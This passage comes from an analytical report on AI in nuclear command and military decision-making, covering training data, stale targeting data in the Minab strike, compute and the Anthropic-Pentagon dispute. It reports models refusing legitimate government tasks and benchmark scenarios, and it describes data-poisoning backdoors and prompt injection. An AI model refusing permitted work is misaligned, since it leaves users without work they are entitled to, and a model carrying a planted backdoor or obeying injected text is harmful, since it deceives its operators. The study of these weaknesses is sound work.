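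The right answer in many of these crises is also unclear. If a government detects preparations for an attack and warns the other side, and no attack follows, the record looks just like that of a false alarm. Michael Handel, a scholar of intelligence, called this the paradox of the self-negating prophecy.

### What stands in for experience

The training data contain a great deal of writing about nuclear war instead of records of its outcomes. Histories come closest to evidence, but they cover American decisions better than Soviet or Chinese ones, and writers repeat good stories more often than well-sourced ones. For example, RSIS credits the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov with preventing a third world war in 1962 by persuading a submarine captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo. The story depends heavily on one fellow officer's later recollections, and other veterans have questioned it.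 Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, so a story that is often retold with confidence can outweigh a careful correction that rarely appears. Developers remove duplicate pages, but retellings in new words are hard to detect.

A model learns from doctrine what a government wants others to believe. The Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, but Warsaw Pact papers found in East Germany after the Cold War included plans for early nuclear use. A model that took the pledge literally would have misjudged Soviet planning, but one that dismissed every such pledge would misjudge a government that meant it.

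Fiction about nuclear crises has a different bias. It favors acting over waiting for better information, because a plot needs action. It is hard to tell how much this affects a model's advice. League and Dawson's games are evidence against a large effect, since their models avoided war when nobody assigned them a goal.

Wargames record what people chose, but the players know that nobody will die, and the designers choose a starting point that makes players consider using nuclear weapons. The results also conflict. Proud Prophet, a Pentagon game in 1983, ended in an all-out nuclear exchange, according to the strategist Paul Bracken. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified American games and found senior players mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all. What a model learned from wargames would depend on which records the developer happened to have.

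Synthetic scenarios are cases that a person or another model invents. A developer can generate as many as they like, but the author of each scenario decides how the adversary reacts, so the model learns the author's theory of the adversary. If the author is itself a model, errors can build up. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lost the rare cases in the original data. Later work found that keeping the original data in the mix largely prevents this, but nuclear crises have produced hardly any original data to keep. Payne's game records are also public, so a developer who doesn't filter them out could train new models on records of older models escalating.

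### When the same sign changes its meaning

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. If x is what the model observes and y is what it must judge, then

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y).

A model's accuracy can drop when only its inputs change. According to 2024 figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Analysts presumably also do worse in bad weather, so comparing their 84% with Maven's 30% would be unfair. The software has probably improved since then, but the drop shows that average accuracy is not a reliable guide to performance in poor visibility.

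A harder case is when inputs look familiar but their meaning has changed. Suppose a hypothetical country has always stored its warheads apart from its missiles. A convoy carrying warheads to the launchers is therefore alarming. Satellites detect such convoys on 1% of ordinary days and on 90% of days when the country is preparing an attack. Later, the country starts routine patrols with armed launchers, so convoys appear on 60% of ordinary days. Later still, it learns to hide its real preparations. The assumed odds that it is preparing an attack on any day, before anyone looks for a convoy, are 1 to 1,000.

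| Period | Convoy on ordinary days | Convoy on days of preparation | Chance of preparation, given a convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads stored separately | 1% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Routine armed patrols | 60% | 90% | 0.15% |
| Patrols, with real preparations hidden | 60% | 30% | 0.05% |

A model that learned only from the first period would report 8.3% in all three periods. That is about 55 times too high in the second period and 165 times too high in the third, when a convoy is a slight sign that nothing is wrong. Testing the model on records from the first period would not reveal the fault.

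A general-purpose model has an advantage over a narrow one when a state changes its patrol policy. Its users can describe the change in one sentence in the context window, whereas the developer of a convoy classifier may need hundreds of new examples. But the users have to know about the change first, and states often keep such changes secret.

### Secret records

The records that would help most are classified: war plans, raw warning data, and intelligence on how foreign leaders behaved in past crises. Public military text is a small and partial substitute. A government could train a model on the secret material, but the model can memorise passages from it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023) recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text word for word from a version of ChatGPT for about $200. Developers have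 since added defences, but they cannot easily prove that a model will never reproduce a given passage.

A database can check a user's clearance before releasing a document, but a model's weights are not separated by clearance level, so anyone allowed to question a model trained on war plans might obtain parts of them. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) raises a related problem, classification by combination, in which specified unclassified facts become classified when combined. A model that summarises many reports constantly combines facts, so it could produce classified information from public documents alone.

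It is safer to keep secret documents out of training and supply them over a closed network only when a cleared user asks a question. Because the model has not been trained on these documents, its answer depends on whether the software finds the right ones.

### How documents reach the model

Before anyone asks a question, retrieval software commonly splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, ranks the passages by their similarity to it and copies the top few into the context window. A common measure of similarity between a question q and a passage d is

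sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

The ranking formula does not account for a report's date or accuracy. If an officer asks about naval facilities on a stretch of coast, a 2013 report that calls a compound a "naval base" may rank far above a 2025 report that describes children in its courtyard, because the older report's wording is closer to the question.

Developers can filter documents by date and source, and instruct the model to give the age of every document it uses. These measures rely on correct labels. If a clerk copied a 2013 description into a new database in 2025, the entry may be dated 2025.

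A model can reason well and still give a wrong answer, because it can only use the information it has. If every passage in its context window describes a site as a naval base, the best-supported answer is that it is one, even if the passages are out of date. *WARBENCH* includes tests of how models handle missing information, but when an entry is outdated, nothing appears to be missing. A well-designed system could still search for a newer image if it had access to the imagery and enough time.

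An enemy can also feed a model misleading data, using decoys, false radio traffic or staged troop movements. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times, estimated that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Text can deceive a model too, as in a prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a document so that a model processing it will follow them.

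False input may come from another model. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) relays a report that an intelligence analysis produced by a human relied on an AI model's false claims. The failure to show where those claims came from is easier to judge than how close war really was. A reader who checked only the author's name would have taken the document for human work.

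### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Press reports citing officials agree that the intended target was a Revolutionary Guard base next to the school.

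The data on the site were years out of date. Yuan (2026), summarising CNN's reporting in Chinese for Xinhua, writes that satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, and images from December 2025 showed people playing in the yard. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents that the school had a website and had been online for years. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note was missed and the military's systems did not share data.

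Commanders had also received warnings. According to Yuan, two target databases, MIDB and MARS, marked the information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. CNN's sources said the Pentagon's leaders pressed hard for targets to be produced quickly. Analysts updated the most urgent entries first, such as those for missile launchers and aircraft. They did not update many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, and senior commanders approved the strikes anyway.

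Accounts of AI's part in this differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the human analysts behind the target list. On this account, the base was probably a "deliberate" target, which the military had selected in advance and kept on a list built over decades. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Maven programme, helped staff plan strikes, and Anthropic's Claude scanned and summarised documents within it. The Decoder, by contrast, cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if those reports are true, they do not show that Claude suggested this target.

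O'Connor notes that press reports citing US officials also blame over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026). US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, declined to comment when reporters asked in March whether AI had a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

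The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, though they could settle some of this. The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. By early July, leaders had not ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). A US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Central Command received the investigation's findings in April, and the official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years. One of CNN's sources said the command had blocked others from looking into the case.

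The public evidence for bad data is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a bad model. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images would have revealed the school. This is plausible if the system had web access and was told to check, but nobody has shown that either was true of Maven for this target. If someone instead asked a model to summarise the existing file, it probably produced a clear, well-written summary that described the site as a naval base.

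Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that harm to civilians often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that an AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. A nuclear option written in advance could likewise contain an outdated target, and a president would have no time to check it.

### Deliberate corruption

The data on Minab were misleading without anyone tampering with them, but an adversary can also corrupt a model's training data on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a hidden fault in every model they trained. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean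 text as the smallest. Developers once assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would protect the largest models because they train on the most text.

In that experiment, a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish, which would at least alert the user. Leading models have far more than 13 billion weights, and it is uncertain whether the same number of documents would affect them or could implant a subtler fault, such as a tendency to play down one country's missile movements.

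Standard tests can miss the effects of false facts in a model's training data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful statements but scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. The researchers caught about 92% of the harmful content by comparing the models' output with a trusted database of medical relationships. A similar check could work for facts such as a missile's range, but not for an adversary's intentions, because no trusted database of those exists.

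States already publish propaganda on a scale that could reach training data. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported on Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of NewsGuard's tests. A later study of four chatbots in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a much smaller effect, with 5% of answers repeating disinformation and 8% referring to the network's sites. Its researchers suggested that chatbots cited these sites mainly when few reliable sources covered a topic.

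Obscure military subjects may be more exposed to planted web pages than famous ones, because fewer good sources discuss them. Thousands of good sources discuss the Cuban missile crisis, but very few discuss a particular missile brigade's recent exercise. Running a civilian model on a classified network gives some protection against planted pages while the model is in use, but not against any that were already in its training data.

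### Simulation and expert-written data

Supporters of military AI argue that training data can be generated when real cases are lacking, and in some fields they are clearly right. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned from about 100 million computer-generated examples and in 2024 solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2023, AI pilots trained largely in simulation flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16.

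In both cases the simulation followed known rules, and the developers could check the results. A computer can verify a geometry proof, and the dogfight team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Missile warning has some of the same advantages, because engineers understand how a missile flies and can compare simulated tracks with real test launches, but they have no comparable way to check a simulated enemy leader.

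Running a simulation more often does not make up for a wrong assumption. The Air Force has explored running wargames thousands of times to improve strategies, according to *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*. Suppose designers assume that an adversary will retaliate with probability q, when the true probability is p. After n runs, the expected squared error of the estimate is

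(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n.

More runs reduce only the second term, the sampling error. If q is 30% and p is 60%, 10,000 runs will almost certainly give an answer within about 1.5 percentage points of 30%. The result would look very precise but be only about half the true value.

Expert-written examples work well for teaching a model how to respond. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, and it learned to respond in a useful style, even to some kinds of request not in the examples. They concluded that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge in pre-training. A few hundred examples by experienced warning officers could thus teach a model to date every source and separate observation from inference, but they would not teach it what an adversary will do, since the officers do not know this either.

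Simulation can still help planners with that question if they vary the assumed chance of retaliation, running the same crisis at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. If one option comes out best every time, its ranking does not depend on the exact figure. If the best option changes at 40%, the staff can ask the commander to judge whether the chance is above or below 40%, and can explain that the simulation did not supply that judgement.

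## The computing power models need and who controls it

During an attack, a headquarters may not have the computing power to simulate a crisis under nine different assumptions or ask a model the same question 20 times. Training a model takes far more computing power than getting an answer from it, but a developer trains each version once, in a data centre far from any fighting. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, requires hardware that works at the moment someone asks a question.

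### Training a model

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan adds that outside estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) says in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. A commenter on the post points out that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, may have taken more, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

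A rough rule for the number of operations is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training. A model that uses 500 billion weights per token would reach 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion tokens. Suppose each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second. One chip would then need about 7,900 years, and 30,000 chips a little over three months. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

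The Pentagon could afford that, but the rest of the work would be harder. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which companies largely keep to themselves. A government model would also become outdated quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters in September that the lead among models changes every month, maybe every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

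Adapting an existing model is far cheaper than training a new one. By the same rule, fine-tuning the model in the example on a billion tokens of military text would take 3 × 10^21 operations, or 0.003% of the computation used in the original training. The chip time would cost about $4,000, though choosing the texts and testing the result would cost much more. Armed forces therefore buy finished models or adapt existing ones, as Scale AI did with Llama 3, and they depend on whoever trained the original.

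Some proposed arms control agreements on AI would rely on inspectors monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN considers Kaplan's figure a problem for such agreements, because a capable model may need a smaller cluster than the agreements' designers assumed.

### Running a model

Producing one token takes about 2N operations. An answer of 10,000 tokens from the model in the example would therefore take about 10^16, a ten-billionth of the training. Memory is usually the harder constraint. A model with W weights, stored with b bits each, fills

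M = Wb/8 bytes.

| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | 10 GB |
| 400 billion | 800 GB | 400 GB | 200 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, a laptop with 16 GB of graphics memory could hold a model the size of EdgeRunner 20B, a military language model. A trillion-weight model would need a server with at least seven 80 GB data-centre chips to hold its weights, and more memory for the text in its context window.

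Memory also limits speed, because the chip has to read every weight it uses for each new token. A laptop that reads 500 GB a second can produce at most 50 tokens a second with a 10 GB model. With a 500 GB model it could produce only one, even if the model fitted in its memory. Data centres are faster because they split the work across many chips. Many large models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so there is less to read.

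A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it answers, which takes 200 seconds at 50 tokens a second. A president with ten minutes to decide would spend a third of that time waiting for the answer to begin. Asking the question 20 times in a row would take more than an hour, while a missile from Russia would land in half that time. A large server could do all 20 runs at once, but a laptop would struggle.

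Staff could shorten the wait by turning the reasoning off, which might make the advice only slightly worse. In the benchmark *WARBENCH*, five models scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of decision quality when they used reasoning, although their advice also complied with the laws of war somewhat more often. The loss might be larger on questions about an adversary's intentions, which those scenarios did not test.

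Software that classifies missile tracks avoids the delay because it calculates a score for each track and doesn't generate text. A 200-second delay hardly matters in a crisis that lasts a week.

### What cloud services do not promise

Most users reach the largest models through a cloud service run in the provider's data centres. Providers usually promise that the service will be available for a set percentage of the time. A promise of 99.99% allows about four minutes of downtime a month, and the customer typically gets a credit on the bill if downtime exceeds the limit. Downtime caused by events outside the provider's control, such as war, usually doesn't count.

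NC3 has to work even after a nuclear attack has begun. An enemy chooses when to attack, so an outage is most likely when the staff need the model most. A service with 99.99% uptime would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being down at a given moment of a crisis only if outages came at random.

On March 1, in the first days of the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit commercial data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power supply. Kahn (2026) reports that the sites went offline and the outages affected banking and payments.

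The Bahrain site may have been attacked twice more. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, relays a report of further damage in early April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies. According to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), the Guards claimed in July to have destroyed the site's central infrastructure, but AWS's public status page did not confirm a strike.

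These data centres were civilian buildings within easy reach of Iranian drones. The US military used AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, but it did not disclose whether the attacks affected its work. Classified systems run on separate infrastructure, and a cloud company can shift work to another region, so the strikes are weaker evidence about how the Pentagon's classified AI would fare than about whether a state at war will treat data centres as targets. If one data centre served both conventional and nuclear staffs, an attack meant to slow a conventional campaign could look like an attack on nuclear command.

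An enemy can get the same result by cutting the connection. Sherman Williams, who invests in defence start-ups, argues in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* that a model "85% as capable" that runs on a disrupted network is better than GPT-5 in a data centre nobody can reach. If capability were a single number, a force limited to one model should choose the local one whenever the chance of reaching the data centre was below 85%. A force could also use both and switch to the local model when the connection failed, provided its staff had practised with it.

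Nuclear systems also need software that stays the same after testers approve it. Cloud providers often replace models on their own schedule, which would force testers to start again. A model on a closed government network is easier to keep unchanged. In a lawsuit over Claude, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that installed Claude models do not change on their own. To alter one, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Freezing a general-purpose model is therefore feasible, but certifying it for nuclear use remains much harder.

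### What shrinking a model costs

*WARBENCH* gives some idea of what a force loses by running a small model locally. It tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the countries and places disguised. Three were commercial, three were large open models, and three were small models with roughly 3 to 4 billion weights each. The small ones ran on a gaming laptop with 16 GB of graphics memory.

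Military-law experts wrote the checklists for judging the answers, and GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 applied them. These three judges were also among the models tested, which could have biased the results in their favour. In a check on 27 scenarios, each judge's legal verdicts matched those of human experts at least 85% of the time.

Size made by far the largest difference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 for decision quality, while the best small model, Phi-3 Mini, scored 0.22, about 26% of Claude's score and far below Williams's 85%. The open model Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.69, or 82% of Claude's score. But its 397 billion weights would take up about 200 GB at 4 bits each, so it would need a server in a bunker or a large aircraft. WARBENCH ran it only through the cloud and did not measure how much performance it would lose at 4 bits.

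The researchers tested quantization on the three small models. In the next table, legal compliance is how often the model gave lawful advice when there was an opportunity to break the laws of war.

| Model | Decision quality at 16, 8 and 4 bits | Legal compliance at 16, 8 and 4 bits | Seconds per decision at 16, 8 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22, 0.18, 0.12 | 35%, 23.5%, 12% | 28.5, 22.1, 18.4 |
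| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19, 0.18, 0.15 | 38.5%, 27%, 14.5% | 31.2, 24.5, 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17, 0.15, 0.10 | 31%, 19%, 7.5% | 26.8, 20.4, 17.1 |

In WARBENCH, compressing model weights from 16 bits to 4 cut decision quality by 21% to 45% and legal compliance by 62% to 76%. The weights took a quarter of the memory, but running time fell by only about 35%. WARBENCH calls these declines in quality and compliance a catastrophic collapse and concludes that compression damages a model's legal safeguards faster than its general abilities.

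That conclusion may not hold for larger models. All three small models performed poorly even at 16 bits, and they fitted on the laptop without compression. In practice, developers quantize larger models to make them fit. For a 16 GB laptop, the useful comparison is between a 20-billion-weight model at 4 bits, which fills 10 GB, and a 4-billion-weight model at 16 bits, which fills 8 GB, but WARBENCH did not make it. Earlier research usually found that 8-bit storage reduces a model's performance very little, so the fall of about a third in legal compliance at 8 bits needs confirming. Some developers now train models to work at 4 bits from the start, which should reduce the loss in performance.

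The study also set a limit of five seconds per decision. The small models almost never met it at 16 bits and met it in fewer than 15% of scenarios at 4 bits. This would rule them out for a task such as shooting down an incoming rocket. But staff who have ten minutes to decide could easily wait 30 seconds for an answer, if the answer were useful.

A headquarters that loses its network loses access to new reports as well as to cloud computing. WARBENCH tested the effect of missing information by deleting sentences from each scenario. Claude's score fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with 20% of the sentences deleted, to 0.74 with 40% deleted, and to 0.52 with 60% deleted. When more than 40% were deleted, models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. If the text about terrain and civilians was gone but the troop numbers remained, they often compared only the numbers. Human officers who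 lost the same facts would also do worse, so only part of the drop is due to the models.

Conflicting reports hurt performance more than missing ones. When contradictory reports replaced 40% of the information, Claude's score fell to 0.48, and models tended to follow one version and ignore the other. This is a serious weakness for nuclear warning, because people recognized the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 when sensor reports conflicted.

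### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A military force needs access to the model as well as suitable hardware. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused.

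On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. The order also affected nuclear work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the warhead laboratories, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

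The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might withhold its product. In a memo of March 2, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. After the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic officials asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. According to Defense One, Michael told reporters this was "a whoa moment" because the Pentagon's leaders saw how much they depended on one company.

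Anthropic replied that its restrictions on military use existed only in the contract. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not see the prompts, change the model, or shut it down, and the government offered the California court no evidence that the company could. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Before the ban, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use its executive had asked about.

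Both sides had doubts about reliability. Amodei argued in emails to Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Pentagon officials worried about hallucinations and about models that might "not follow instructions", according to Defense One, but deployed Claude widely because they were anxious to get some generative AI into service. The two sides disagreed more about who should decide which uses the model was reliable enough for than about how reliable it was.

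Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and it struck down one of the two risk designations. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit left the other in place by a two-to-one vote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets sabotage and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

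The rulings also dealt with control over different periods. The California court considered a model already in use, which Anthropic cannot access. The appeals court's majority considered future versions, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's statement that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". In nuclear command, no supplier could interfere with an installed model during a ten-minute warning, but an NC3 system stays in service for decades and would need many new versions of its model.

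A supplier's training can also make a model refuse work. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government tasks more than once. The California court examined one such episode and found it minor. A health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. *WARBENCH* found larger effects in commercial models, with GPT-5.4 Pro refusing 25 of the 136 scenarios. All three commercial models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet states. Versions built for governments should refuse less often, but testers would have to check this region by region before a crisis.

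Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree. For now, the surviving supply chain risk designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Michael said in September that about 90% of the classified work, including everything on Maven, had already moved to other models. He expected the rest to follow by the end of that month.

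### Using more than one supplier

Michael now thinks relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, and wants several suppliers. Military users have since received versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one company withdraws or falls behind. But moving 90% of the classified work took about six months, so a second supplier helps in a crisis only if its model is already installed and staff have tested it.

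Replacing one model with another can also change the advice. In the benchmark by CSIS and Scale AI, GPT-5.2's nuclear-option rate was about one and a half times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Staff who had learned to judge one model's recommendations would have to learn to judge the other's. If both models ran in the same data centre, a drone strike on it would stop both.

Contracts can restrict where a model runs as well as what it does. OpenAI's agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks, announced soon after Anthropic's refusal, allows its models to run only in the cloud. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, argued that this safeguard prevents the models from becoming part of weapons or sensors, because an autonomous weapon needs a model on board. The safeguard is limited, because a connected device can send a question to the cloud and act on the reply. The restriction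 also makes the models less dependable for nuclear command, since an airborne command post could use one only while its link to the data centre worked.

According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves. The ban addresses Michael's fear of a shutdown during an operation, but it does not settle who will train the next version.

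Military users may also get less from a leading model than civilians do. One official told Vincent about getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect a model to an inbox. Tests of the civilian product can therefore overstate what a military staff would gain from the same model.

An open model avoids much of this dependence. Once a force has downloaded the weights, nobody can withdraw them, and its engineers can install copies on any hardware capable of running the model. But the two open models that scored highest in WARBENCH, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, are Chinese. American officials would have good reason to keep them out of NC3, because a hidden fault from training is very hard to rule out.

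Countries that buy American models depend on the US government as well as the company. Constantin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India, a nuclear-armed state, lost access overnight. A government that wants a model no foreign supplier can withdraw has to keep a copy of an open model or train its own. At under 10^26 operations, more governments could afford the computing for training than outside estimates had implied, but they would still need researchers who can match the companies' methods.

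## Whether breadth is a strength or a weakness

A general-purpose model will attempt almost any task that government staff can put into words, whether the government trains the model itself or rents it. Breadth is the range of tasks and inputs that one model accepts. It differs from size, the number of weights, and from capability, how well the model performs. Phi-3 Mini, the best of the small models in *WARBENCH*, is broad because it will attempt a translation, a legal question or an air-defence plan, but it has only about 4 billion weights and its military decisions were poor. A chess program is narrow but beats every human player. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, traces today's broad models to 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models. Earlier models usually learned a single task, such as recognising images.

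Critics argue that breadth makes a model impossible to test properly and easier to attack. They add that one update can change its behaviour in every task, and that rivals who rely on the same few models may make the same mistakes. Some of these problems come from breadth itself, and others arise because most broad models are commercial products.

### Testing without an operating domain

An operating domain is the range of inputs and conditions for which engineers specify and test a system. The idea comes from self-driving cars. A developer may show that a car is safe on a motorway in clear weather without showing that it is safe in a city or in snow. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the idea to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that evaluating a general model's risks is "intractable" without a stated domain, because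 the model has too many applications, each with its own risks. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), operating domains have become a key instrument in several regulatory frameworks.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is to test one model for many uses. Suppose an intelligence centre uses a model for 5 tasks, in 10 languages, on 8 kinds of document and in 6 kinds of crisis. That makes 2,400 combinations. If each needs 3,000 error-free trials, the centre has to check 7.2 million answers. At five minutes each, that would take one person 300 working years.

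Testers could instead draw 3,000 cases at random from all the combinations. But suppose the model always fails at one combination, such as summarising Korean legal documents during a naval blockade. If all combinations are equally common, this fault adds only one error per 2,400 answers, so the model could still meet a limit of one error per thousand. There is also a 29% chance that the sample would contain no such case. Missile-track software has far fewer combinations to test because users can't ask it about unrelated subjects such as Korean law.

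A narrow system can still meet conditions that its designers did not foresee. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the Patriot was a mature system with a narrow job and decades of testing. When the assumptions built into it stopped holding, the operators had no way to question the sensor data.

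Khlaaf proposes assessing the risks of each intended use of a general model, and considers it unproductive to demand that evaluators first test the model for every conceivable task. Khlaaf does not conclude that general models should never be used in safety-critical work.

*Assured autonomy* (2025) quotes the researcher Cummings, who considers generative AI "simply too dangerous" for safety-critical systems. The paper's own explanation is that nothing in a model's training ensures that its answers will satisfy hard constraints or be reliable in rare conditions. Developers can partly fix the first problem by using ordinary software to reject plans that violate a constraint, such as a plan that sends an aircraft beyond its range.

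### What an adversary can attack

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an adversary can try to influence it or steal from it. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial foundation models enlarge the attack surface of the armed forces that adopt them.

Khlaaf and her co-authors think AI policy has neglected uses that already kill people, namely intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Governments worried that AI would help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, so they concentrated on models trained with very large amounts of computing power and on keeping model weights secret. But commercial models learn from personal data, which can also help an army find and track people, and outsiders can extract some of that data without obtaining the weights. The paper cites as a precedent Israel's Lavender and Gospel, two targeting systems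 that relied on personal data in Gaza, though neither is a foundation model.

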